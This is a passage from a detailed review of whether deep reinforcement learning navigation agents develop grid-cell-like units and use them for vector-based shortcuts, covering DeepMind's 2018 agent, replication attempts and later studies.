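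*Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) gives a more accurate short account. It describes an LSTM trained on locations, velocity and head direction to predict where the agent would move, and notes that grid-like patterns appeared only with dropout.

### Code and replication

Banino and colleagues promised to release the code for the supervised experiments within six months of publication. They withheld the code for the reinforcement learning agents because it used proprietary components, but said their descriptions were detailed enough for others to replicate the work. The game environment was already public, and they added their two multi-room tasks to it. According to *Grid cells and their potential application in AI*, DeepMind also patented the method under the title "Performing navigation tasks using grid codes".

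The supervised code was released. *GridTorch released* (Pompe, 2020) links to the DeepMind version, written for the software library TensorFlow, and presents a new version for PyTorch, another such library. The new version includes weights from a network already trained in TensorFlow. These make the network easy to examine, but finding grid-like units in them would not replicate the original result, because they are that result in another format. A replication would require training a new network, which Pompe's code also allows.

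Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, came closest to an independent check. They trained networks with DeepMind's code under all four combinations of two learning rates (10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³) and two clipping thresholds (10⁻⁵ and 1). Hexagonal maps appeared only with the original paper's settings, the low learning rate and the strict clipping threshold. Square patterns began to appear at the higher learning rate and became widespread when clipping was also loose. The check supports the original finding but also shows how narrow its conditions are. Li and colleagues present example maps instead of counting the units that pass a threshold for grid-like activity, so their results cannot confirm the 25 per cent figure.

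Li and colleagues also placed all the simulated place cells in only part of the arena. The network still reached a very low loss, but its maps had no apparent grid structure. So even with the original code, a network can perform well on the training task without developing grid-like units.

An informal replication had a similar outcome. In *Grid-Cells*, an undated hobby project, R-Stefano rebuilt the network in TensorFlow and trained it to locate itself with a mean error of 12 cm, but found no grid-like units in the linear layer. This is weak evidence against the original result because the project used trajectories of 800 steps instead of 100, and its description leaves out the learning rate and the clipping threshold, the two settings that Li and colleagues found to be decisive.

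Researchers have continued to use the design. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a path-integration network with a 128-unit LSTM and a 256-unit linear layer with 50 per cent dropout, using place and head direction cells as targets. *Deep Learning-Emerged Grid Cells-Based Bio-Inspired Navigation in Robotics* trains a supervised LSTM on the paths of a simulated wheeled robot. Both follow the supervised half of the 2018 work, for which code was available.

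No independent replication of the complete agent appears to have been published. Anyone attempting one would have to resolve some gaps in the description. For example, Banino and colleagues list the images and velocities that went into the shared store, but not the true positions, although the supervised loss requires place and head direction targets. They also write that they took the settings for the agent's path-integration network from the best stand-alone network, but the supplementary tables give a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for the stand-alone network and 10⁻³ for the one in the agent.

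Li and colleagues obtained square patterns at the higher value. They also saw them in their own network, which combined vision with an LSTM somewhat as the agent does. The agent's inputs and other settings differ from theirs, so these results do not contradict the 21.4 per cent that Banino and colleagues report. But they do mean that the stand-alone replications cannot confirm the agent's grid-like units, which no outside group seems to have reproduced.

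## Do agents trained only on reward develop grid-like units?

The DeepMind agent doesn't show whether reward alone can produce grid-like units, because its grid-like units formed in a module trained on position targets. Other researchers have trained navigation agents only on reward and examined what the agents' units respond to. None of the six studies below reports that this training produced grid-like units. However, only Lan and colleagues are known to have tested for them, and their environment was so small that a hexagonal pattern would have been hard to find.

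An agent that learns only from reward isn't trained to predict its position, but it can still receive rough coordinates as input at every step. Some of the agents below had such inputs, which reduced how much they had to work out.

### A new board on every trial

Lan and colleagues studied how people and agents find a goal in a place they hardly know. The environment was an 8-by-8 board with a picture of a different object on each square. The pictures and their positions changed on every trial, so remembering earlier boards didn't help. The paper gives a total of 401 participants across three experiments, but the group sizes add up to 501.

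Each trial began with an overhead view of the board, with the pictures hidden. The participant clicked highlighted squares 16 times to reveal between 2 and 16 landmarks, then clicked one more square to reveal the goal. Navigation started four steps from the goal, on a square whose picture the participant had not seen. From then on, the screen showed only the pictures on the current square, the four neighbouring squares and the goal.

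Participants could move by clicking an up, down, left or right arrow, or by clicking the picture of a neighbouring square. Both methods led to the same four squares. The pictures appeared in random order, so their place on the screen gave no clue to direction. Lan and colleagues treated an arrow click as a sign of vector-based navigation and a picture click as a sign of transition-based navigation. For example, someone who believes the goal lies to the north-east can click the up arrow without recognising any of the pictures, while someone who sees the goal among the pictures can click it without knowing which direction it is in.

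In the first experiment, 200 people navigated under four conditions: free choice between the two methods, arrows only, pictures only, and random alternation. They reached the goal fastest with free choice. If the statistical model uses natural logarithms, they needed about 10 per cent more steps with arrows only than with free choice, 32 per cent more with random alternation and 88 per cent more with pictures only. When free to choose, they used arrows for 73.8 per cent of steps on open boards and 63.6 per cent on boards with obstacles. They were more likely to switch to pictures when the goal or a landmark was next to them. People who relied almost entirely on one method did worse than those who mixed the two.

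A second, pre-registered experiment with 100 people confirmed this pattern of switching. In the third, with 201 people, one group chose which squares to reveal before setting off and later needed fewer steps than a group that saw randomly chosen squares.

### Training agents on the same task

The agents were 20 copies of one network, each starting from different random weights. The network had an LSTM of 100 units, followed by separate layers for choosing actions and for estimating future reward. Lan and colleagues trained each agent for about 8.4 billion steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

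Because the board changed on every trial, the weights could not store a map of any particular board. They had to hold a general method for finding goals, while the LSTM's activity kept track of the current board. This is called meta-learning. Lan and colleagues froze the weights before testing, so any adaptation to a new board came from the LSTM's activity alone.

The agents skipped the map-reading phase and received estimated coordinates for the goal and for any landmark on their square or a neighbouring one. These estimates included random errors based on those of the human participants. The agents also received the displacement from their last move and, on boards with obstacles, the obstacles' coordinates. An agent standing on a landmark at about (3, 4), with the goal at about (6, 5), could subtract to find that the goal was about three squares east and one north. After leaving the landmark,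 it would have to add up its moves to update that estimate.

The agents behaved much like the human participants. When free to choose, they used direction actions, the equivalent of arrows, for 73.2 per cent of steps, and they too favoured pictures near landmarks and goals. But with pictures only, the agents needed about 3.6 times as many steps as with free choice, again assuming natural logarithms, whereas people needed about 1.9 times as many. Obstacles also slowed the agents more clearly than they slowed people.

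These agents could head for a goal on an unfamiliar board, across squares they had never visited. This is a form of geometric inference, although the rough coordinates in their input made it much easier.

### Spatial, landmark and conjunctive units

To find out what the LSTM units responded to, Lan and colleagues ran each agent on four boards with two landmarks each, 1,000 times per board. They averaged every unit's activity on each square, smoothed the resulting map slightly, and tested whether the activity depended on which quadrant of the board the agent was in, whether it was at or next to a landmark, or both.

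| Type of unit | Activity depended on | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Quadrant only | 22.9% |
| Landmark | Landmarks only | 6.4% |
| Conjunctive | Both, separately or in combination | 65.8% |

The remaining 4.9 per cent fitted none of these types. Many of the spatial units were most active near the edge of the board, like border cells in the brain. The broad conjunctive category includes both units for which quadrant and landmarks had separate effects and units that responded to particular combinations of the two.

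This classification could not have identified grid-like units. A unit with fields spread evenly over the board would have about the same average activity in all four quadrants, so it would not count as spatial. Lan and colleagues therefore calculated gridness scores separately and inspected the highest-scoring units. They found no strong evidence for grid cells in their networks.

### Silencing the vector and transition units

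Lan and colleagues also sorted units by how well their activity predicted the network's preference for each action. They called the ten units in each network that best predicted direction actions "vector" units, and the ten that best predicted picture actions "transition" units. Ten units that predicted neither served as a control. One figure caption and the description of the decoding analysis give 20 units per group, but ten per group fits the total of 600 units in one of the statistical tests (three groups of ten in 20 networks).

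Linear models decoded the positions of the agent and the goal more accurately from the vector units, and the presence of a neighbouring landmark or goal more accurately from the transition units. In one representative network, the vector units' activity patterns were arranged much like the squares of the board, especially after the agent had met a landmark. Before that, the agent had little information about where it was.

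Lan and colleagues then silenced one group at a time. When only arrows were available, silencing the vector units harmed performance more than silencing either of the other groups. When only pictures were available, silencing the transition units did the most harm. When both kinds of action were available, agents without vector units used arrows less, and agents without transition units used pictures less.

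The pattern is consistent, but less surprising given how the groups were selected. Removing the ten units most closely tied to an output is likely to disturb that output, and the control units were the ones least closely tied to it. Random groups of ten would have made a stricter comparison. The ablation shows that different units supported the two kinds of action, but not how the vector units represented direction, and the result does not require those units to be grid-like.

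### Why the board can hardly reveal a hexagonal pattern

A triangular lattice with spacing a has 2/(√3·a²) fields per unit of area. On a board of 64 squares, this gives the following numbers:

| Spacing, in squares | Expected number of fields | Distance between rows, in squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.33 |

A widely spaced pattern barely repeats before the board ends. Narrower spacing fits enough fields, but each is about one square across, with a gap of about one square to the next. The agent stands only at the centres of squares, so the recorded peaks have to fall there too, and no equilateral triangle can have its corners at such points. At a spacing of four squares, for example, equilateral triangles need rows 3.46 squares apart, but the rows must be three or four squares apart. This gives triangles with sides of 4, 3.6 and 3.6 squares,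 or of 4, 4.5 and 4.5.

These distortions alone would not hide every lattice, but the gridness score is also calculated from little data. Shifting a copy of the map by four squares along a row leaves only 32 overlapping squares, and with five fields on the whole board, the overlap would contain two or three. The correlation then depends on very few values. The autocorrelogram extends only seven squares from its centre along each axis, while the smallest ring that Banino and colleagues used had a radius of eight bins, so their procedure could not be applied here without first dividing the squares into smaller bins.

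The shape of the board also does little to favor a hexagonal code. The agents move in four directions at right angles, so a repeating code aligned with the rows and columns would suit their movements better. Such a code would form stripes or squares, which lower the gridness score. The agents also don't need a repeating code to represent position precisely, because one unit can easily represent the eight possible values of each coordinate.

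The test found no grid-like units, but they were unlikely to form and hard to detect under its conditions. The result provides little evidence about whether reward-trained agents develop them when moving freely in a large arena.

### Agents that find their way by sight

Agents in larger simulated rooms have developed other kinds of spatial units. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, trained agents with a 240-degree view of a square room 2.75 m across. In the guidance task, the agent had to use the coloured walls as landmarks to reach an unmarked goal that stayed in the same place. In the aiming task, a red cylinder marked the goal, which moved every ten trials. The agent received a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for each step.

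The network passed the camera image through three convolutional layers and then a layer of 50 units, which fed the outputs for the possible actions. It had no recurrent connections, so it chose each action from the current view alone. It therefore could not perform path integration, which is one of the main reasons to expect grid-like units.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng varied the actions as well as the task. Some agents used allocentric actions, defined relative to the room, such as moving north. Others used egocentric actions, defined relative to the agent, such as turning left. Agents that learned guidance with allocentric actions developed place-like units, whose fields clustered around the goal. Agents that learned aiming with egocentric actions mostly developed egocentric vector units, which are active when the cylinder is at a particular distance and direction from the agent. Agents could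 also learn guidance with egocentric actions, but they developed no place-like units.

The type of action also affected how well agents navigated from new starting points. When Vijayabaskaran and Cheng trained agents on 80 per cent of the starting points and tested them on the rest, those with allocentric actions found the unmarked goal more reliably, and their advantage grew in larger rooms. This is evidence that these agents had learned more than memorised routes, but the goal never moved, so they did not have to compute a vector to a new place.

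To see which units mattered, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng added random noise to the activity of either one unit at a time or all units of one type. In the guidance task with allocentric actions, noise in place-like units impaired performance most with either method. The single-unit result is more informative because it does not depend on how many units of each type there were. In the aiming task, noise in any single unit, of any type, was catastrophic, so the egocentric vector units were no more important than the others.

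They did not test for grid-like units. Their classification had categories for place-like, egocentric vector, direction-dependent and view-selective units, and a unit with many regularly spaced fields would probably have been classed as "other". Their maps were also heavily smoothed. If the width they give for the smoothing filter is in bins, as seems likely, a lattice with a spacing of 66 cm (the average in DeepMind's stand-alone network) would keep only about 5 per cent of its contrast. Even if they had found grid-like units, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the agents moved between the points of a hexagonal grid.

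In the guidance task, the number of place-like units rose as Vijayabaskaran and Cheng increased dropout, and was highest when dropout silenced half of the layer's units at random. Banino and colleagues used the same rate in their linear layer and obtained grid-like units, but they trained a recurrent network with position targets. Dropout therefore seems to encourage regular spatial responses in both cases, but not to determine which kind.

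A smaller network also developed place-like units. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a standard test in which a rodent must find a platform hidden under cloudy water. Their agent moved around a square arena and saw the colour and distance of the walls along 12 lines of sight. Its recurrent layer had 16 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler relatives of the LSTM.

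The agents learned to go straight to the platform on almost every attempt when the walls were different colours. When their only guide was a small poster on the north wall, some circled the arena or went to a corner first. The platform was always in the same place, so even an agent that took a straight path could have simply learned which action to take for each view. Some agents also trained on extra tasks, such as naming the quadrant they were in, which gave them crude position targets, so only the agents without these tasks learned from the original reward alone.

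Liu and Borisyuk found units that resembled place cells and head direction cells. Agents with more direction-sensitive units used direct routes more often. Their methods include maps of activity by location and by direction, but no gridness score. Each layer had 16 units, so it would contain only about four grid-like units if they were as common as in DeepMind's stand-alone network.

### Hexagonal fields that came from the design

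In a master's thesis, *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, Berg (2025) combined reinforcement learning with hexagonal fields that were built in rather than learned. Berg trained agents to survive in a two-dimensional world where they had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agents had a 512-unit LSTM and saw only their immediate surroundings, so they had to remember useful places that were out of view.

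Berg compared agents trained only to survive with others that also had to estimate their own position. A linear decoder could not accurately read position from the LSTM of the agents trained only to survive. Adding the position target improved both decoding accuracy and the agents' performance. Decoding was most accurate for an agent with 90 per cent of its weights removed. Its 50 most informative units were almost as good for decoding position as all 512, while the 50 least informative were no better than chance. Berg calls this a lesion analysis, but it only changed which units the decoder could use, and the agent did not have to navigate without the excluded units.

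Some agents also had continuous attractor networks, a standard model of grid cells. In such a network, fixed connections keep a bump of activity on a sheet of units, and the bump moves across the sheet as the agent moves. Because the sheet's edges join up, the bump keeps returning to the same units, which gives each one a repeating pattern of fields. The wiring produces this pattern, so the agent does not have to learn it.

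The agents made little use of these modules. Adding them improved neither the learning curves nor the decoding of position. In one design, training could adjust how far the bump moved with each step, and it made the movements so large that some modules no longer gave a useful indication of position. In another, training made the bump move at a constant speed regardless of what the agent did. Berg notes that the decoder was linear and could have missed more complicated uses of the modules. Still, reward was not enough in these agents to make a ready-made grid code useful, let alone produce one.

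This fits the LSTM result. An agent that can survive with a rough estimate of its position is under little pressure to develop a precise code for it. Berg's tests of the LSTM units relied on decoding and on correlations with the attractor modules, so they do not rule out grid-like units in the LSTM.

### Shortcuts without known grid-like units

Liu and Borisyuk (2024) found in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that reward-trained agents can learn to use a shortcut. Each agent had to reach an unmarked corner at the end of a corridor. A pink wall usually blocked the direct way into the corridor, so the agent had to go round by a distant entrance. In some episodes the wall was open, with a probability p that stayed fixed for each agent throughout training.

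All agents quickly learned the long route. When the shortcut was open, those trained with p at 0.3 or more eventually used it almost every time, whereas those trained with p at 0.1 used it about half the time. Even an agent with p at 0.1 would have met the open shortcut at least about 3,000 times, because training lasted for 6 million steps after the agent first became reasonably successful and no episode lasted more than 200 steps. The results show how much exposure the agents needed to learn the shortcut, but they do not show whether the agents could infer one they had never seen.

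Liu and Borisyuk mapped the activity of each of the 64 GRU units in the network's recurrent layer and grouped the maps by similarity. The groups reflected features such as the corridor, its entrance, the goal corner and the edges of the arena. This method is poorly suited to finding grid-like units, because averaging lattices with different offsets would blur them into an almost uniform map. They did not test for gridness, and they left ablation to future work.

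They did find that the layer encoded the agent's intended route. Before the agent entered the corridor, the overall pattern of activity differed depending on whether it was going to take the shortcut or the long way round. This difference grew during training, even when the researchers made all agents follow the same recorded movements, which ruled out changes in behaviour as the cause. But the spatial maps of individual units stabilised early, while the agents were still learning to use the shortcut, so a stable record of position was not enough to use the shortcut well.

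*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans and colleagues, 2023) describes a case closer to geometric inference. The agents could not see and sensed only their own movement. They were given a goal's position relative to their starting point and reached it about 95 per cent of the time in buildings new to them. They followed walls, remembered events from about 1,000 steps earlier and took shortcuts. A separate decoder could reconstruct a map of the surroundings from the agents' memory, and some units responded to collisions. The reported findings include neither grid-like units nor a test for them.

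The six studies differ both in what they tested and in how new the agents' routes were:

| Study | Test for grid-like units | New routes |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Yes; no strong evidence, on a very small board | Yes, on new boards, with rough coordinates supplied |
| Vijayabaskaran and Cheng | No | New starting points or new positions of a visible goal |
| Liu and Borisyuk, water maze | No gridness score in the methods | Random starting points, fixed goal |
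| Liu and Borisyuk, shortcut | No | Shortcut already encountered in training |
| Berg | No gridness result for the LSTM; hexagonal fields built into separate modules | Return trips to remembered places |
| Wijmans and colleagues | None reported | Shortcuts in new buildings |

The agents of Wijmans and colleagues and those in the shortcut study thus take shortcuts, but nobody has checked whether their networks contain grid-like units. The agents of Lan and colleagues take direct routes over unfamiliar ground, and researchers who looked for grid-like units in their networks found none. A more decisive test would train an agent on reward alone in a large, open arena, require it to keep track of its position between landmarks, and compare its units' gridness scores with those of shuffled maps.

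## Can an agent with grid-like units take shortcuts it was never shown?

The DeepMind agent took shortcuts it had never used, including one through a corridor whose interior it had never seen. The agents that Banino and colleagues compared it with mostly did not. The grid-like units may not explain this difference, because the agents also differed in several other ways.

There were two main comparison agents. The place-code agent had a similar policy network but no grid codes. It received the true activities of simulated place and head direction cells, both for its current position and for the goal. The plain A3C agent received no position code at all. Every visit to the goal earned 10 points, so a score of 289 means about 29 visits in an episode. These are the average scores over 100 episodes:

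| Environment | Grid cell agent | Place-code agent | A3C agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square arena | 289 | 238 | 112 |
| Multi-room maze ("goal-driven") | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 |
| Multi-room maze with changing doors ("goal-doors") | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 |
| Larger maze with changing doors | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 |
| Linear sunburst maze | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 |

Episodes in the larger maze lasted 210 seconds instead of the usual 90.

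### Returning to a hidden goal

In the square arena, the grid cell agent usually went straight back to the unmarked goal after finding it the first time. It reached the goal about every 3.1 seconds, including the initial search, compared with every 3.8 seconds for the place-code agent. The grid cell agent's score did not change when Banino and colleagues removed the distant buildings that indicated direction.

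A version of the agent trained without the goal grid code scored 123, little more than the A3C agent, although it still received the current grid code. The full agent therefore depended on the stored goal code to find its way back.

In another test, Banino and colleagues froze a trained agent's weights and let it reach the goal six times. They then replaced the goal grid code with the grid code from a random place the agent had visited. The agent went directly to that place and circled it, although there was no goal there. They compare this to a rodent in a water maze that keeps searching where the platform used to be. They illustrate the result with sample paths but do not give a success rate.

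This is good evidence that the policy network used the goal code as a destination, since changing that input changed where the agent went. But the substitution replaced the activity of all 256 linear units at once, and only about 55 of them were grid-like, so it does not show which units the policy network used. The paper also does not report the same test on the place-code agent, which also returned to the goal from random positions and might well have followed a false place code.

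### Decoding distance and direction

If the policy network computes a vector to the goal, its activity should contain the goal's distance and direction. Banino and colleagues looked for both in the network's LSTM over 200 episodes, after the agent had reached the goal for the first time and restarted elsewhere. They allowed eight steps for the agent to work out its position, then took four samples from the next 12. By then the agent could know where the goal was, but it had not had time to learn a route from its new position.

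They used ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. They fitted it to the later part of each episode and tested it on the early samples, measuring accuracy as the correlation between predicted and true values. Direction here means direction relative to the environment, not to the agent's own heading. The table shows how much higher the correlations were for the grid cell agent:

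| Comparison | Distance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Square arena, against the place-code agent | +0.17 | +0.22 |
| Goal-driven maze, against the place-code agent | +0.44 | +0.52 |
| Goal-driven maze, against the A3C agent | +0.57 | +0.66 |

The result for direction is more informative than the one for distance about whether the agent computes vectors. The policy network also has to estimate future reward, which depends on how far away the goal is, so any agent that estimates reward well will have something like distance in its activity, even if it doesn't compute vectors. Estimating reward does not require the goal's direction relative to the environment, but subtracting one position from another would produce it.

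A decoder can also find information that the agent does not use. To check whether the agent used it, Banino and colleagues compared decoding errors with how accurately the agent headed for the goal over the next few steps. Larger errors went with less accurate headings, but the relationship was weak. The absolute correlation was about 0.22 for both distance and direction, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The comparison also covered only the policy network, so it does not show that the vector information came from the grid-like units.

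### Mazes with walls and changing doors

The two multi-room mazes were about 2.7 m on each side. The layout, wall textures, landmarks and goal location changed with every episode. The goal was a recognisable object, so the agent could see it from nearby. In the goal-doors maze, doors also opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal, so the best route kept changing.

Changing the doors lowered the grid cell agent's score by 18 per cent and the place-code agent's by 65 per cent. Banino and colleagues attribute the difference to vector-based navigation. The two agents with external memory did poorly in both mazes.

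However, the agents could have done well without computing vectors. Although the layouts were new, Banino and colleagues kept the centres of the simulated place cells and the distant buildings fixed across episodes, so a given spot in the square had much the same position code whatever walls surrounded it. The maze was an 11-by-11 grid, which allows at most 14,520 combinations of starting square and goal square. Training lasted a billion steps, or about 185,000 episodes. Even at ten goal visits per episode, that is an average of more than 100 trips for each combination. A policy network could have learned the right heading for each combination separately and used its camera to get round the walls.

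The larger maze is a better test because it contains positions outside the original square. Banino and colleagues extended the goal-doors maze from 2.7 m to 4.25 m in one direction, froze the weights, and tested the best trained copy of each agent. The grid cell agent reached the goal far more often than the others. In an example maze, its estimate of future reward fell roughly with straight-line distance from the goal, even outside the training area. This suggests that its position code remained useful there.

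The place-code agent's low score there is harder to interpret. The agent did worse than the A3C agent, which had no position code, so the place code may have been misleading in the new area. Banino and colleagues do not mention adding place cells for the extra 1.55 m. If they added none, the place code could not distinguish positions there, and the comparison shows little about place codes that cover the whole maze.

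Banino and colleagues also tested one professional game player, who had ten practice episodes in each maze before 20 test episodes. The grid cell agent outscored the player in both mazes. The player averaged 261 points in the goal-driven maze and 240.5 in the goal-doors maze. In its announcement, DeepMind described the agent as performing at a "super-human level". The agent trained for the equivalent of about 4,600 hours in each environment, while the player practised for only 15 minutes but had a lifetime's experience of finding the way. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it difficult to draw direct conclusions. The place-code agent nearly matched the player in the goal-driven maze, so human-level scores there are not evidence of vector-based navigation.

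### The linear sunburst maze

Banino and colleagues based their first shortcut test on the sunburst maze, which the psychologist Edward Tolman used to study rats. Tolman's maze had several paths fanning out from a central point, while theirs had five evenly spaced corridors running side by side between the agent's start and the goal, each with a door at the end nearest the agent.

At the beginning of an episode, only door 5 was open, so the agent had to reach the goal by that route. All five doors then opened for the rest of the episode. After each visit to the goal, the agent returned to the same starting position, facing the same way, and the goal stayed in the same place. The agents had trained in the goal-doors maze and had never encountered this one, and their weights stayed frozen.

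Once the doors were open, the grid cell agent strongly preferred the corridors that led most directly to the goal. It averaged about 12 visits per episode, compared with about six for each of the other two agents. The corridor preference is consistent with an agent that uses the goal's direction to choose its route, since one that only repeated its first successful route would keep using door 5.

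Because the goal never moved, the test cannot show whether the agent would choose a different corridor for a different goal. The agent also made many trips in each episode, so it could have tried a direct corridor by chance and then kept using it. Its LSTM can store recent experience even when the weights are frozen. The captions on the corridor-use charts do not specify whether they count only the first trip after the doors opened.

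All three agents had trained with changing doors, where using a new opening often brought more reward, so they had practice taking shortcuts before they encountered this one. This shared training cannot by itself explain why they differed in the sunburst maze, but the comparison agents had learned far less from it. They scored 90.5 and 48.7 in the goal-doors maze, against the grid cell agent's 284.3, so they were already weaker at using new openings before the shortcut test began. The grid cell agent scored about twice as much as the place-code agent in the sunburst maze, compared with about three times as much in the goal-doors maze. The sunburst result may therefore reflect the same difference in skill rather than a separate ability to infer shortcuts.

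### The double E-maze

The second shortcut test required the agent to cross ground it had never visited. The maze had a central room with three corridors on each side, arranged like two letter Es back to back. The goal was at the bottom left or bottom right, depending on the episode, and the shortest route to it was through the bottom corridor on that side.

Banino and colleagues trained the agents for this test in the same maze. During training, the bottom corridors stayed closed at both ends, so the agents could neither enter them nor see inside. On each side, either the top or the middle corridor was open, and which one changed at random after each goal visit. In the test, all the corridors opened once the agent first reached the goal. The agent then started each trip from the middle of the central room, facing north.

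For this maze, they report effect sizes, which are the difference between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation:

| Comparison | Training maze | All corridors open |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cell agent against place-code agent | 0.27 | 1.89 |
| Grid cell agent against A3C agent | 2.99 | 12.77 |
| Place-code agent against A3C agent | 2.92 | 14.87 |

With the bottom corridors closed, the grid cell and place-code agents performed about equally well. Once the corridors opened, the grid cell agent clearly preferred the shortcut, while the other agents continued to use the longer routes they had learned. The place-code agent still did much better than the A3C agent, with an even larger effect size than the grid cell agent's against A3C. This is possible because effect sizes depend on how much scores vary as well as on their averages.

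Banino and colleagues describe the difference of 0.27 as not significant, yet their 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.24 to 0.29, excludes zero. The interval is probably too narrow. Their intervals for comparisons between agents extend about 10 per cent of the effect to either side, which is roughly what their formula gives without its first term. With 100 episodes per agent, the full formula gives about −0.01 to 0.55, which is consistent with a non-significant difference. The correction hardly matters for large effects such as 1.89. These intervals measure only variation between episodes, not variation between separately trained agents.

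The double E-maze provides stronger evidence than the sunburst maze. The two agents with position codes were equally good at the training task, so a difference in general skill cannot easily explain why only one took the shortcut. The agents also had no remembered transitions through the closed corridor, so transition-based navigation is an unlikely explanation.

An agent that simply took the nearest open door every time would also have found the shortcut, because the bottom corridors were closest to the central room. The goal changed sides but was always at the bottom, so the bottom corridor was the right choice in every episode. A better test would sometimes put the goal at the top, or make the new corridor a dead end.

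Another possible reason the place-code agent missed the shortcut is that place cells with fields inside the closed corridor would hardly ever have been active during training, so the policy network had little chance to learn how to respond to them. Many units in the grid cell agent's linear layer have several fields, so the units active inside the corridor would also have been active elsewhere, though not in the same combination. A code made of plain coordinates would have the same advantage without any grid-like units.

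### Did the grid-like units make the difference?

An agent whose position code included grid-like units took shortcuts that agents with a particular place code, or with no position code, usually missed. In an article published in Nautilus, Banino called the work a "proof of principle that grid cells are used for taking shortcuts", but this claim is broader than the behavioural tests support. Experimenters have to rule out the other differences between the position codes before attributing the shortcuts to the grid-like units.

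One of these differences is the width of the fields, which had a standard deviation of 7.5 cm in the place-code agent. At 30 cm from its centre, such a field falls to exp(−8), or about 0.03 per cent of its peak, before the activities are scaled to add up to 1. Two places more than about half a metre apart therefore share almost no active cells, and the policy network would have to learn the relation between each pair.

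Banino and colleagues tried widths of 7.5, 25 and 75 cm for the place code in the square arena and kept 7.5 cm because it earned the most reward. The place-code agent also received its true position, whereas the grid cell agent had to estimate its own but still performed better.

Banino and colleagues also built two place-code agents to match the fields of the grid-like units. They counted 660 fields in those units and found that their sizes clustered around standard deviations of 8.2, 15.0 and 21.7 cm. One matched agent had 660 place cells, divided among the three sizes in similar proportions. The other had 256, the same as the number of units in the grid cell agent's linear layer. These agents scored 212 and 225 in the square arena, below the original place-code agent's 238, so the number and size of fields do not account for the grid cell agent's advantage there. The matched agents' scores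 in the shortcut mazes are not reported. Neither agent had very broad fields alongside narrow ones, a combination that Zhao and colleagues later used to guide an agent over longer distances.

The place-prediction agent is a closer comparison. It had the same path-integration network as the grid cell agent, trained the same way, but its policy network received the place and head direction predictions from the output units instead of the activity of the linear layer. It did substantially worse in the multi-room mazes. Both agents had a network trained to track position, so the grid cell agent's success also depended on the form in which its policy network received the position.

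The grid-like pattern is only one feature of the linear layer's activity. The place-prediction agent's outputs add up to 1, and most are close to zero, as in the narrow place code. The linear layer has no such constraint, so many of its units can be active at once and their activity can change gradually as the agent moves. Reinforcement learning may work better with this kind of input whether or not the units' maps are hexagonal.

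A more direct control would use the linear layer of a network that tracks position but has no grid-like units. The stand-alone network that Banino and colleagues trained without dropout could have served this purpose, but they do not list an agent built on such a network among their comparisons. If that agent had taken the same shortcuts, the grid-like units would have been unnecessary. Failure would have made the case for them much stronger, though dropout may also affect the code in other ways. An agent given plain coordinates for itself and the goal would have been another useful comparison.

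The grid cell agent's stronger performance does not seem to depend on selecting a few lucky copies. Banino and colleagues trained 60 copies of each main agent with different random starting weights and settings. They plotted training performance for only the better half, but the grid cell agent was also the most robust across all 60 in the square arena and both multi-room mazes. In a more direct test of the units, they silenced the most grid-like ones in the goal code, which lowered the score more than silencing random units did. Grid-like units are probably not necessary for shortcuts in general, since Wijmans and colleagues' agents took shortcuts after training on reward alone and had no known grid-like units.

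### Later agents with grid codes

Walczak, Aalishah and colleagues (2025) later supplied one of the missing comparisons in *EDEN*. They gave a simulated robot a grid code defined by a formula. Each of its 72 units adds three waves running in different directions and sets negative values to zero, which produces a hexagonal pattern. The units cover three spacings, 12 offsets and two orientations. A policy trained with PPO received the units' activities along with the robot's heading and speed, and had to reach a fixed goal from random starting positions.

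Walczak and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One received its x and y coordinates, another received the camera image, and the third received the goal's horizontal position in the image, found by the object detector YOLO. They tested all four in an open room and in a room divided by a wall, using a simple simulator (MiniWorld) and a more realistic one (Gazebo). In Gazebo, every agent also received distance readings from a laser scanner.

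The agent with the grid code reached the goal in 99 per cent of episodes in the open rooms and more than 94 per cent in the divided ones. The agent with plain coordinates succeeded in the open rooms but failed in the divided ones. In MiniWorld, it failed all 1,000 test episodes in the divided room. In the divided Gazebo room, the agent with the object detector learned fastest and most steadily, but the agent with the grid code ended with a comparable success rate.

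In one respect, the comparison with coordinates is a better control than any in the 2018 study. Walczak and colleagues trained the policy on grid activities calculated from the robot's true position, so the grid and coordinate agents both had exact information about where they were, and only its form differed. They then trained a separate network to estimate the grid activities from camera and movement data. The agents with images didn't have an exact position during training, so the comparison with them is less even.

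The result suggests that a periodic code can make it easier to learn a route around a wall. Two coordinates change slowly across a room, so a network may need a lot of training to act differently on opposite sides of a thin wall. The 72 periodic activities change much more over the same distance. But the grid code also had far more inputs than the coordinates, and the experiment didn't include an agent with a place code or one with the same number of striped units. The advantage may therefore come from having many inputs at several scales rather than from the hexagonal pattern.

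*EDEN* does not test shortcuts or geometric inference. The goal never moved, so the policy network received no goal code and could simply learn which way to go from each position. No new routes opened after training.

The robot study, *Deep Learning-Emerged Grid Cells-Based Bio-Inspired Navigation in Robotics*, does not address the question either. Its simulated robot moved around an enclosure 6.4 m on each side, and the network only estimated position and heading. The experiment included no policy for choosing actions, no goal and no comparison agent. The best units had gridness scores between 0.65 and 0.73, but the study does not report how many units passed a threshold. The experiment shows that grid-like units can develop from these paths, but not that they help a robot navigate. The study nevertheless presents the results as support for the theory that grid cells are essential for vector-based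 navigation.

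## What happened when the agent's grid-like units were silenced?

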